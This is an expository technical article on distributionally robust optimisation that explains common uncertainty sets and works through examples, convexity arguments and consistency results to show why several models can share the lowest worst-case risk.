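# Distributionally robust optimisation and the non-uniqueness of its solutions

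## What does distributionally robust optimisation minimise?

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions or training models when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The modeller specifies a set of distributions that might be the true one, then looks for the decision or model with the lowest worst-case expected loss across that set. Operations researchers use the method to set stock levels and choose portfolios. In machine learning, its main use is to protect against distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Several models can have the same lowest worst-case loss, yet they may behave quite differently on every distribution other than the worst one.

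### From average risk to worst-case risk

Training starts from a loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example $z$. For a classifier, $z$ is an input together with its correct label, and the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss under a distribution $P$ is the model's *risk* on $P$, written $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; z)]$. Nobody knows $P$, so standard training puts equal weight on each of $n$ training examples and minimises the average:

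$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the model class, the set of all models that training could return. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation.

Average loss gives little weight to rare cases. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. In a standard dataset, words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictory pairs. A model can score well on average by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, but fail on contradictory pairs that contain no negation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains a second problem, caused by sampling error. A solution that minimises average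 loss on a sample is partly fitted to random variation in that sample, so its average loss there tends to understate its true risk, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

The robust problem replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

In the formula, the expectation is the risk of one model $\theta$ on one distribution $Q$. The maximum of this risk over the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Q}$, which many papers call an ambiguity set, is the model's *worst-case risk*, $R(\theta)$. Mathematicians write a supremum instead of a maximum when no distribution in the set attains it. The outer minimum picks a model with the lowest worst-case risk. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues present the problem as a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker chooses first and a fictitious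 adversary replies with the most damaging distribution. The worst distribution can therefore change from one model to the next.

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the empirical distribution, the robust problem is ordinary training. At the other extreme, if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on some set of possible outcomes, the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes this as the case where the decision-maker knows only the distribution's support, meaning which outcomes are possible.

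An invented example shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose the model class contains only four models, and 90% of the training examples come from a majority group.

| Model | Risk on majority | Risk on minority | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.282 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

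Ordinary training returns A. The robust objective rules out A because A's risk on the minority is 0.50, but it does not distinguish between B, C and D.

### Three common uncertainty sets

**Mixtures of named groups.** The modeller divides the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and lets $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The proportions of the groups may change arbitrarily, but the distribution within each group stays fixed. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The maximum risk over all mixtures is therefore the largest of the $m$ group risks, and the robust problem is to minimise the risk on the worst group.

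Sagawa and colleagues applied this version, known as group DRO, to image and text classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background. The four combinations of bird and background form the groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model does not use group labels to make predictions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes the effect as a search over group weights that emphasises groups with higher loss, whereas average-risk training would favour the largest groups.

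**A divergence ball around the data.** Here $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution whose divergence from the empirical distribution $\hat{P}$ is at most a radius $r$. A $\phi$-divergence looks at the ratio of the probability under $Q$ to the probability under $\hat{P}$, applies a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, and averages the result under $\hat{P}$. The best-known case is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ gives weight $q_i$ to the $i$-th training example, the condition reads

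$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log(n q_i) \le r$$

The adversary may re-weight the examples as long as the weights are not too far from equal. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the worst case has a closed form called exponential tilting, in which an example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cite an application to portfolio selection, in which Calafiore (2007) trades return against risk when the probabilities of a finite list of scenarios are uncertain in this sense.

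Such a ball ignores which shifts are likely. If it is broad, it can produce overly pessimistic models that prepare for implausible distributions, which is partly why Sagawa and colleagues chose groups. The method is also sensitive to outliers because it gives more weight to examples with high losses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling* cites a remedy called DORO, which discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples.

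**A Wasserstein ball.** The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures the cheapest way to reshape one pile into another. In its simplest form, moving a unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$ costs the distance between them:

$$W_1(Q, \hat{P}) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi} \, \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for transporting $\hat{P}$ to $Q$. The uncertainty set contains every $Q$ whose transport cost is at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, which can only re-weight outcomes already in the data, a Wasserstein ball can place probability on outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

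In binary classification, a linear classifier predicts a label from the sign of $w^\top x$. Moving the data by an average distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the classifier's average loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss, and large weights $w$ make that slope steep. According to Kuhn and colleagues' 2019 tutorial, robust training with a Wasserstein ball is often equivalent to regularised training, which minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Users of support vector machines and logistic regression had already been adding such penalties for years for other reasons.

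### From minimax statistics to machine learning

The decision rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s treated statistical inference as a game against nature and studied procedures that minimise the greatest risk over the possible states of the world. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied worst-case reasoning to an inventory problem in which a newsvendor must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues say in their 2024 survey that the field widely regards Scarf's study as its first paper. Economists arrived at a related criterion in 1989, when Gilboa and Schmeidler formulated maxmin expected utility for people who dislike unknown probabilities. Early uncertainty sets fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share the same moments, and in the 2010s researchers turned to balls around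 the observed data. In 2022 Rahimian and Mehrotra surveyed links to risk aversion, chance constraints (conditions that must hold with a given probability) and regularisation. Researchers have also applied DRO to language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that runs group DRO on a small proxy model to decide how much of each kind of text should go into pre-training.

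### One value, possibly many minimisers

A minimisation problem has a value and a set of minimisers. The value is the lowest attainable worst-case risk, $v^* = \min_\theta R(\theta)$. The minimiser set contains every model that attains it:

$$\Theta^* = \{\theta \in \Theta : R(\theta) = v^*\}$$

In the four-model example, the value is 0.30 and the set $\Theta^*$ is {B, C, D}. Members of $\Theta^*$ are called *worst-case minimisers*, or *tied models* when there is more than one. Numerical training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so in practice the relevant set is often the Rashomon set, which contains all *near-minimisers*, the models whose risk is within a stated tolerance of the lowest.

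Most of the theory concerns the value. One typical guarantee, which Kuhn and colleagues set out for Wasserstein balls, assumes a ball wide enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. With at least that probability, the true risk of every model in the class is no higher than its worst-case risk. This bound is the same for tied models. It would be 0.30 for B, C and D, and we couldn't tell from it which of them will do better than that, or by how much.

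Results on what happens as data accumulate also cover optimal values better than minimisers. According to Wang (2026), the convergence of optimal values is well understood, but a unified analysis of solution sets is largely missing, especially for problems with constraints. For uncertainty sets that shrink as the sample grows, Wang and Liu (2026) prove that the values converge under compactness and continuity assumptions, but that the minimisers converge only in the "outer" sense. This means that any limit of robust minimisers is a minimiser of the limiting problem, but some minimisers of the limiting problem may never appear as limits.

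Minimising $\varepsilon x$ over $x$ between 0 and 1 shows the asymmetry. For every positive $\varepsilon$, the only minimiser is $x = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, every point of the interval is a minimiser, but no sequence of minimisers for positive $\varepsilon$ approaches $x = 1$. Outer convergence alone does not determine which of several tied minimisers a training procedure will approach.

### How tied models can differ

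Two models can differ only in their parameters. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same.

Models that compute different functions can also have equal risks. For example, two bird classifiers might each mislabel one landbird photograph in ten, but not the same ones. Their error rates on landbirds would be equal, but they would disagree on up to a fifth of those photographs.

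Finally, models may differ in *risk profile*, a model's expected loss on each distribution in the uncertainty set. With group mixtures, the $m$ group risks determine the profile, because the risk on any mixture is their weighted average. B has the profile (0.20, 0.30) and C has (0.30, 0.12). A model's *slack* on a distribution is its worst-case risk minus its risk there, so B has slack of 0.10 on the majority and C has slack of 0.18 on the minority. Models with different risk profiles must be different functions, and different functions must have different parameters. However, different parameters can give the same function, and different functions can have the same risk profile. Counting parameter settings therefore overstates the variety among tied models, and comparing risk profiles can miss some of it.

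Risk profiles also supply a way to rank tied models. A model $\theta$ is *admissible* if no other model $\theta'$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta'; z)] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

with strict inequality for at least one $Q$. Economists would call such a model Pareto efficient. D fails the test, since B equals it on the minority and beats it on the majority. B and C both pass, each being better than the other somewhere. So does A, whose risk on the majority is the lowest of the four, although A is not a worst-case minimiser at all.

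Some writers use "admissible" more loosely, for whatever the problem allows. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues call decisions and loss functions "admissible" if they are available to the decision-maker, and Poursoltani (2023) calls the members of the uncertainty set "admissible distributions". D is admissible in this loose sense because it belongs to the model class, but it is not admissible in the strict sense.

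### What "semantic consistency" means

Two models with identical risk profiles may still have learned different things. *Semantic consistency* is agreement between trained models in what they have learned, at three levels: their answers on new inputs, the features they rely on, and their internal representations. This report uses these levels as a working definition because the term has no standard one for models tied under a robust objective.

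Two classifiers can make the same predictions using different features. Suppose one Waterbirds classifier uses the shape of the bird and another uses the background. They would agree on every picture in a test set that contained only waterbirds at sea and landbirds in woods, but they would disagree on a waterbird on land. Comparing their internal representations requires a method that ignores the order of the hidden units, since swapping units doesn't change what the network computes.

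Statistical consistency, which Wang studies for optimal values and solution sets, means convergence to the right answer as the sample grows. It differs from consistency between runs, because a method can be statistically consistent in its optimal value while two runs on the same data return models that compute different functions.

Research on language models has a third meaning, in which a model should give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) gives the example of an inconsistent model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC but "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC. A model that answered ABC both times would be consistent but wrong. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the name "semantic stability" for a related measure, the share of paraphrases that receive the most common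 answer, averaged over a dataset. The model always chooses its most probable next word, so random sampling does not affect the result.

An early measure, which *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, takes $n$ paraphrases with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and computes the share of pairs that match:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y_j)$$

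Exact matching penalises two sentences that express the same idea in different words. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) therefore replaces the equality test with a function that checks whether they agree in meaning, such as a paraphrase detector. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) adds that the criterion for agreement depends on the task and on how the variants arise. For example, "yes" and "ja" should match if one prompt is a German translation of the other.

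All of these measures compare one model with itself, so two tied models could each score perfectly and still give contradictory answers to every question. The pairwise formula also applies to tied models if $y_i$ is the $i$-th model's answer to one fixed input, but it then measures only the first level, agreement in answers.

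## Why can many models share the lowest worst-case risk?

A model's worst-case risk depends only on the distributions where its risk is highest. Its risk on any other distribution can rise or fall without changing the worst case, as long as it stays below the maximum. Average loss, by contrast, changes when the loss on any group with positive weight changes.

For mixtures of groups, let $r_g(\theta)$ be the risk of model $\theta$ on group $g$, so that $R(\theta) = \max_g r_g(\theta)$. Call a group *binding* if it has no slack, that is, if $r_g(\theta) = R(\theta)$. Suppose that moving the parameters in some direction $d$ leaves the risk on every binding group unchanged. The other groups start strictly below the maximum, and if their risks vary continuously with $\theta$ they are still below it after a small enough step $t$. Therefore

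$$R(\theta + t d) = R(\theta) \quad \text{for all small } t.$$

If $\theta$ minimises the worst-case risk, so does every model on that stretch. The tie can extend until the risk of some group that was below the maximum rises to meet it.

A tie of this kind requires not only slack but also some combination of parameters that can change without affecting the binding groups. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and its risks on two groups are $4 + \theta^2$ and $(\theta - 1)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the second group has slack of 3, but any change in $\theta$ raises the risk on the first group, which is binding, so $\theta = 0$ is the only minimiser.

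### A worked example with three groups

Take a linear model that predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, with squared loss and three groups.

| Group | Input $x$ | Target $y$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | noise with mean 0 and variance 4 | $4 + \theta_1^2$ |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | $(\theta_2 - 1)^2$ |
| C | (0, 1) | −1 | $(\theta_2 + 1)^2$ |

On group A the model predicts $\theta_1$, so its expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(\theta_1 - y)^2] = \theta_1^2 - 2\theta_1\mathbb{E}[y] + \mathbb{E}[y^2] = \theta_1^2 + 4$. No model can get below 4 on this group, because the noise is unpredictable. Groups B and C have the same input but opposite targets, as might happen if two teams of annotators disagreed about the same item.

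The larger of the risks on B and C is $(1 + |\theta_2|)^2$, so the worst-case risk is

$$R(\theta) = \max\{\,4 + \theta_1^2,\; (1 + |\theta_2|)^2\,\}.$$

This is never below 4. It equals 4 exactly when $\theta_1 = 0$ and $|\theta_2| \le 1$, so the minimiser set $\Theta^*$ is the segment from $(0, -1)$ to $(0, 1)$.

| $\theta_2$ (with $\theta_1 = 0$) | Prediction at (0, 1) | Risk on A | Risk on B | Risk on C | Worst-case risk |
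|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The models at the two ends make opposite predictions on the input (0, 1). One is perfect on B and as bad on C as the objective allows, and the reverse is true of the other.

All the models on the segment are admissible, so discarding dominated models would not remove any of them. To check this, suppose some $\theta'$ is at least as good as the tied model $(0, t)$ on every group. On A, this requires $\theta_1' = 0$. On B, it requires $|\theta_2' - 1| \le 1 - t$, which gives $\theta_2' \ge t$, and on C, it requires $|\theta_2' + 1| \le 1 + t$, which gives $\theta_2' \le t$. Hence $\theta' = (0, t)$, and no other model dominates it.

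The length of the segment depends on the noise in group A, even though that noise carries no information about B or C. If the variance is $v$ instead of 4, there are three cases:

- For $v > 1$, group A determines the value. The minimisers have $\theta_1 = 0$ and $|\theta_2| \le \sqrt{v} - 1$.
- For $v < 1$, groups B and C determine the value, which is 1. The minimisers have $\theta_2 = 0$ and $\theta_1^2 \le 1 - v$, so the model is now free on group A.
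- For $v = 1$, the only minimiser is $(0, 0)$.

The solution is therefore unique only if the groups are exactly equally hard. Otherwise, the model can vary on the easier groups without raising the worst-case risk. When $v = 9$, $\theta_2$ can range from −2 to 2, and models with $\theta_2$ outside $[-1, 1]$ are dominated.

### Convexity and uniqueness

The tied models in the example form an unbroken segment because the objective is convex. Suppose that $\Theta$ is a convex set and that the risk under each distribution is a convex function of $\theta$. A maximum (or supremum) of convex functions is convex, so $R$ is convex too. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are both worst-case minimisers, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

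$$R(\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta') \le \lambda R(\theta) + (1-\lambda) R(\theta') = v^*.$$

Since no model has a worst-case risk below $v^*$, the blend has worst-case risk exactly $v^*$. The set of minimisers is therefore convex, so a convex problem has no minimiser, one minimiser or infinitely many.

This fact doesn't apply to the weights of a neural network, because the risk is not convex in them. Averaging the weights of two networks that differ only in the order of two hidden units makes those units identical and usually changes the output. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss is, averaging the networks' predictions instead gives a worst-case risk of at most $v^*$, although the averaged predictor may not belong to the original model class.

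For uniqueness the risk needs to be *strictly* convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two different models is strictly below the average of their values. Suppose this holds under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, and suppose two different models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ both have worst-case risk $v^*$. Let $m$ be their midpoint and let $Q_m$ be a distribution that attains the worst case at $m$. Then

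$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_m}[\ell(m; z)] < \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{Q_m}[\ell(\theta; z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{Q_m}[\ell(\theta'; z)] \le \tfrac{1}{2}R(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\theta') = v^*.$$

This contradicts the definition of $v^*$ as the lowest worst-case risk, so there is at most one minimiser.

Guan, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims Under Distributional Ambiguity*, use the same argument for an investor who maximises expected utility and holds a claim, such as an insurance liability. The claim's distribution lies somewhere in a $\phi$-divergence ball, and its dependence on the market is unknown. If utility is strictly concave in wealth, the investor has at most one optimal strategy. To prove this, they must first show that some distribution of the claim attains the worst case, which requires compactness conditions and a duality theorem. For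 problems with a finite list of scenarios, *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) obtains a unique minimiser for one type of ball when the loss in every scenario is continuous and strictly convex on a closed, bounded, convex set. A minimiser exists because the set is closed and bounded.

If no distribution attains the worst case, strict convexity is not enough. Suppose that $\theta$ ranges from −1 to 1 and that the uncertainty set contains distributions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ with risks

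$$r_k(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1 - \theta^2}{k}.$$

The risk under each $Q_k$ is strictly convex in $\theta$. But as $k$ grows, the risk rises towards 1 for every $\theta$, so all the models have the same worst-case risk of 1. The strict inequality that holds for each $Q_k$ becomes an equality in the limit.

Strict convexity under every distribution is also a strong requirement. For a linear model with squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk is $2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[x x^\top]$, so the risk is strictly convex only if the inputs drawn from $Q$ span the whole input space. Group A's inputs all equal (1, 0), so its risk is flat in $\theta_2$ and not strictly convex. With group mixtures, the risk must be strictly convex for each group separately, since the adversary may put all the weight on one group. If a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, its risk is not strictly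 convex under any reweighting of the data.

Uniqueness also affects how the solution responds to small changes in the problem. *Upper semicontinuity* of the solution set means that after a small enough change, all the new solutions lie close to the old set. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) derives this property for a convex decision problem whose data can vary. It then adds strict quasiconvexity, which is weaker than strict convexity and requires the cost at any point between two decisions to be strictly below the larger of their two costs. With this condition, the solution is unique and changes continuously with the data.

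When the minimiser is not unique, a small change in the data can make the solution jump. Suppose that 1% of the examples labelled as group A come from group B. The risk on A becomes $0.99(4 + \theta_1^2) + 0.01(\theta_2 - 1)^2$, which decreases slightly as $\theta_2$ rises towards 1. The only minimiser now has $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 \approx 0.99$. If the mislabelled examples come from group C instead, symmetry gives $\theta_2 \approx -0.99$. In both cases the lowest worst-case risk falls only from 4 to about 3.96, but the labelling error determines which of two opposite answers the model gives.

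### Least favourable distributions

Often one distribution accounts for the whole difficulty of the worst-case problem. A distribution $Q^*$ in the uncertainty set is *least favourable* if the lowest risk that any model can reach on it equals the lowest worst-case risk:

$$\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta; z)] = v^*.$$

In the three-group example, group A is least favourable, since no model gets below 4 on it. In other problems $Q^*$ may be a mixture of several groups.

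If such a distribution exists, every worst-case minimiser $\theta^*$ also minimises risk under it. The proof is one line:

$$v^* = \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta; z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta^*; z)] \le R(\theta^*) = v^*.$$

The two ends are equal, so both inequalities are equalities, and the risk of $\theta^*$ on $Q^*$ is exactly $v^*$. If $Q^*$ is a mixture of groups, this risk is a weighted average of group risks, none of which exceeds $v^*$. The average can equal $v^*$ only if every group with positive weight has risk exactly $v^*$. All tied models therefore have the same risk on every group that $Q^*$ includes, and can differ in risk only on the groups it leaves out, which are B and C in the example.

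For squared loss, two tied models must also make the same predictions on inputs drawn from $Q^*$, provided the class contains the model that predicts their average, as a linear class does. Let $f$ and $f'$ be their prediction functions. The averaged model's risk under $Q^*$ is the average of the two risks minus $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[(f(x) - f'(x))^2]$. No model in the class has a lower risk under $Q^*$ than the tied models, so the subtracted term must be zero, and $f$ and $f'$ agree with probability one under $Q^*$. This argument does not constrain their predictions where $Q^*$ has no mass. Group A puts no mass on the input (0, 1), and the tied models predict anything from −1 to 1 there.

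However, a model that minimises risk under $Q^*$ need not minimise worst-case risk. Any model with $\theta_1 = 0$ is optimal for group A, including one with $\theta_2 = 10$, whose risk on group C is 121. Training only on the least favourable distribution would ignore the limits that groups B and C place on the tied set.

A least favourable distribution exists when the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the value, and some distribution attains the outer maximum after the swap. For finitely many groups, Sion's minimax theorem justifies the swap if the model class is convex and each group risk is a continuous convex function of $\theta$. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, interpret the result to mean that solving the robust problem amounts to selecting one distribution from the uncertainty set and using it in place of the unknown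 true distribution. This describes the optimal value correctly, but as group A shows, minimising risk on the selected distribution can also yield models that are not optimal for the robust problem. Their definition of robustness assumes, "for conceptual simplicity", that the true problem has a single optimiser, so it does not address ties.

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, study when an optimal rule for the hardest distribution in the uncertainty set also minimises worst-case risk, if the learner may use any prediction rule, including a randomised one. They define a distribution's conditional entropy as the lowest expected loss attainable on it, so the hardest distribution is the one with the highest conditional entropy. Their weaker theorem assumes a finite number of inputs and outputs, a bounded loss, a convex and closed uncertainty set, and a closedness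 condition on the available losses. Under these assumptions, *some* optimal rule for the hardest distribution minimises worst-case risk. Their stronger theorem guarantees this for *every* optimal rule, but requires the optimal rule to vary continuously with the distribution.

Predicting a coin toss shows why the stronger version needs continuity. Suppose the coin may have any bias and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess. A fair coin is the hardest to predict, and every strategy is wrong half the time against it, including always guessing heads. But always guessing heads has a worst-case risk of 1, because the coin may always land tails. Only guessing at random with equal probabilities keeps the worst-case risk at one half. Continuity fails because the optimal guess jumps from tails to heads as the probability of heads passes one half. If the forecaster instead reports a probability of heads and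 the loss is the squared error, the best report changes continuously with the bias, and the best report for a fair coin, 0.5, also minimises the worst-case risk.

For ordinary linear regression, Farnia and Tse, in the same paper, keep the distribution of inputs fixed at the training sample and let the relation between inputs and targets vary, provided certain averages match those in the data. Least squares then minimises the worst-case squared error among all prediction functions. But every distribution in this uncertainty set has all its mass on the training inputs, so any function that agrees with the fitted line at those inputs has the same risk profile, whatever it predicts elsewhere. The restriction to straight lines determines the predictions at new inputs.

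### How fragile uniqueness is

A small change to the uncertainty set can remove an exact tie. Suppose the modeller caps each group's share of the total weight at $c$, with $c$ at least ½ and below 1. The adversary can no longer put all the weight on group A, so it puts $c$ on the group with the highest risk and the remaining $1 - c$ on the group with the next highest.

To find the new minimiser, give A the weight $c$ and give the rest to whichever of B and C is worse. For every model, the worst-case risk under the cap is at least

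$$c\,(4 + \theta_1^2) + (1 - c)(1 + |\theta_2|)^2 \;\ge\; 4c + (1 - c) = 1 + 3c,$$

with equality on the right only at $\theta = (0, 0)$. At that point the group risks are 4, 1 and 1, so the capped worst-case risk is exactly $1 + 3c$. The minimiser is therefore unique for every $c$ below 1, however close.

The least favourable distribution has changed too, and now gives A a weight of $c$ and splits the remaining $1 - c$ equally between B and C. Because it puts some mass on the input (0, 1), the prediction there must be 0.

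But the capped objective only weakly favours that prediction. For a model $(0, t)$ with $|t| \le 1$, the capped worst-case risk is $4c + (1 - c)(1 + |t|)^2$, which exceeds the minimum by

$$(1 - c)(2|t| + t^2).$$

The excess is $3(1 - c)$ at the two ends, where $|t| = 1$, so a tolerance of that size again allows every $\theta_2$ from −1 to 1.

| Cap $c$ | Lowest worst-case risk | Tolerance that readmits the whole segment | Tolerance as a share of the lowest risk |
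|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 3.70 | 0.30 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 3.97 | 0.03 | 0.8% |

With a cap of 0.99, a training run that stops within 1% of the optimum could return either the model that answers 1 or the one that answers −1. The uniqueness theorem holds for this problem, but it doesn't determine which model such a run returns. With a cap of 0.5, the objective values of the same models differ widely.

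Curvature gives a general way to measure this. A function is *strongly convex* with constant $\mu > 0$ if it curves upwards at least as fast as the quadratic $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Around its minimiser $\theta^*$ this implies

$$R(\theta) \ge v^* + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2,$$

so every near-minimiser within tolerance $\tau$ lies within a distance $\sqrt{2\tau/\mu}$ of $\theta^*$. A small $\mu$ makes this a weak bound.

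Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study linear decision rules with uncertainty sets that limit the average squared distance data points may move. They rewrite the inner maximum using an extra variable $\lambda$, which penalises moving the data. For a small enough radius $\delta$, they prove that the resulting objective is strongly convex near the minimiser, with a constant of at least $\kappa_1\sqrt{\delta}$ for some positive $\kappa_1$. The average loss on the original data may lack this curvature, as in their example of least squares with fewer data points than coefficients, where infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well.

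A short calculation for squared loss explains how moving the data can separate vectors that average loss treats as equal. Suppose that only the inputs can move, not the targets. Moving an input by $\Delta$ changes the prediction by $\beta^\top \Delta$, which is at most $\lVert\beta\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. If the average squared movement is at most $\delta$, the root-mean-square error can rise by at most $\sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert\beta\rVert$, and moving the inputs along $\beta$ in proportion to the errors achieves this. The worst-case risk is therefore

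$$R(\beta) = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (y_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2} + \sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert \beta \rVert\right)^2.$$

When there are more coefficients than examples, many vectors $\beta$ make identical predictions on the training inputs. These vectors have the same average loss, but the shortest has the lowest worst-case risk, and each set of such vectors contains exactly one shortest vector. The group example has no similar penalty on length because reweighting groups never creates a new input.

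Blanchet and colleagues' theorem requires the loss to be convex and twice differentiable, with bounded second derivatives and local strong convexity, and the data distribution to have finite fourth moments. It also requires the loss to have a non-zero slope on at least part of the data for every candidate $\beta$. For squared loss, this excludes interpolating models, whose errors are all zero. Such models usually exist when there are more coefficients than examples, so the theorem covers the paper's least-squares example only if the set of candidates leaves them out.

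The guaranteed curvature also shrinks with the radius $\delta$. Substituting $\kappa_1\sqrt{\delta}$ for $\mu$ in the distance bound makes the bound proportional to $\delta^{-1/4}$, so dividing the radius by 16 doubles the range of near-minimisers it allows at a fixed tolerance. A uniqueness theorem is therefore more informative when it comes with a curvature constant and the accuracy of the optimiser.

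Blanchet and colleagues also show that, for a small radius and any fixed non-zero $\beta$, only one distribution attains the worst case. This doesn't imply that only one model minimises the worst-case risk. At $\theta = (0, 0)$ in the original three-group problem, group A has a much higher risk than B or C and is the only worst distribution, but the model is still one of infinitely many minimisers.

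### What more data can settle

A finite sample gives only an estimate of the worst-case objective. The convergence theorems published in 2026 establish only outer convergence, which means that as the sample grows, the estimated solutions approach the tied set but not necessarily any one member of it. The theorems therefore do not show that the ties disappear with more data.

Let $R_n$ be the robust objective computed from $n$ examples and $R_\infty$ its limit. The key quantity is the largest gap between them over all models, $\Delta_n = \sup_\theta |R_n(\theta) - R_\infty(\theta)|$. If $\theta_n$ minimises $R_n$ and $\theta^*$ minimises $R_\infty$, then

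$$R_\infty(\theta_n) \le R_n(\theta_n) + \Delta_n \le R_n(\theta^*) + \Delta_n \le R_\infty(\theta^*) + 2\Delta_n.$$

As $\Delta_n$ goes to zero, the limiting risk of $\theta_n$ approaches the minimum. If the model class is compact (closed and bounded, for a finite list of parameters) and the objective is continuous, every limit point of the sequence $\theta_n$ is a minimiser of $R_\infty$. Wang (2026) uses this argument in *Statistical Consistency of Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization* to prove outer convergence. The argument does not distinguish between minimisers, so it cannot show that the sequence converges to a particular one.

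In Wang's setting, the uncertainty sets shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate, and $R_\infty$ is the ordinary risk under that distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Consistency of Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the analysis to mixtures with uncertain weights, but the set of possible weights also shrinks to a point. In group DRO, the weights can still vary however large the sample is. The inequality above still applies, because the gap between two maxima is no larger than the largest gap between the corresponding group risks. If the estimated risk on each of finitely many groups converges uniformly over a compact model class, $\Delta_n$ goes to zero and the minimisers of the estimated worst-case risk approach the set of models that share the lowest true worst-case risk.

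In the three-group example, suppose the sample from group A has mean target $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s$. The estimated risk on A is $(\theta_1 - \bar{y})^2 + s^2$, while B and C have no noise to estimate. When $s > 1$, the minimisers have $\theta_1 = \bar{y}$ and $|\theta_2| \le s - 1$. As the sample grows, $\bar{y}$ tends to 0 and $s$ tends to 2, so this segment converges to the one from $(0, -1)$ to $(0, 1)$. A procedure that returned the upper end for even sample sizes and the lower end for odd ones would always return an exact minimiser. Its worst-case risk would converge to 4, but its prediction at the input $(0, 1)$ would keep alternating between values near 1 and −1.

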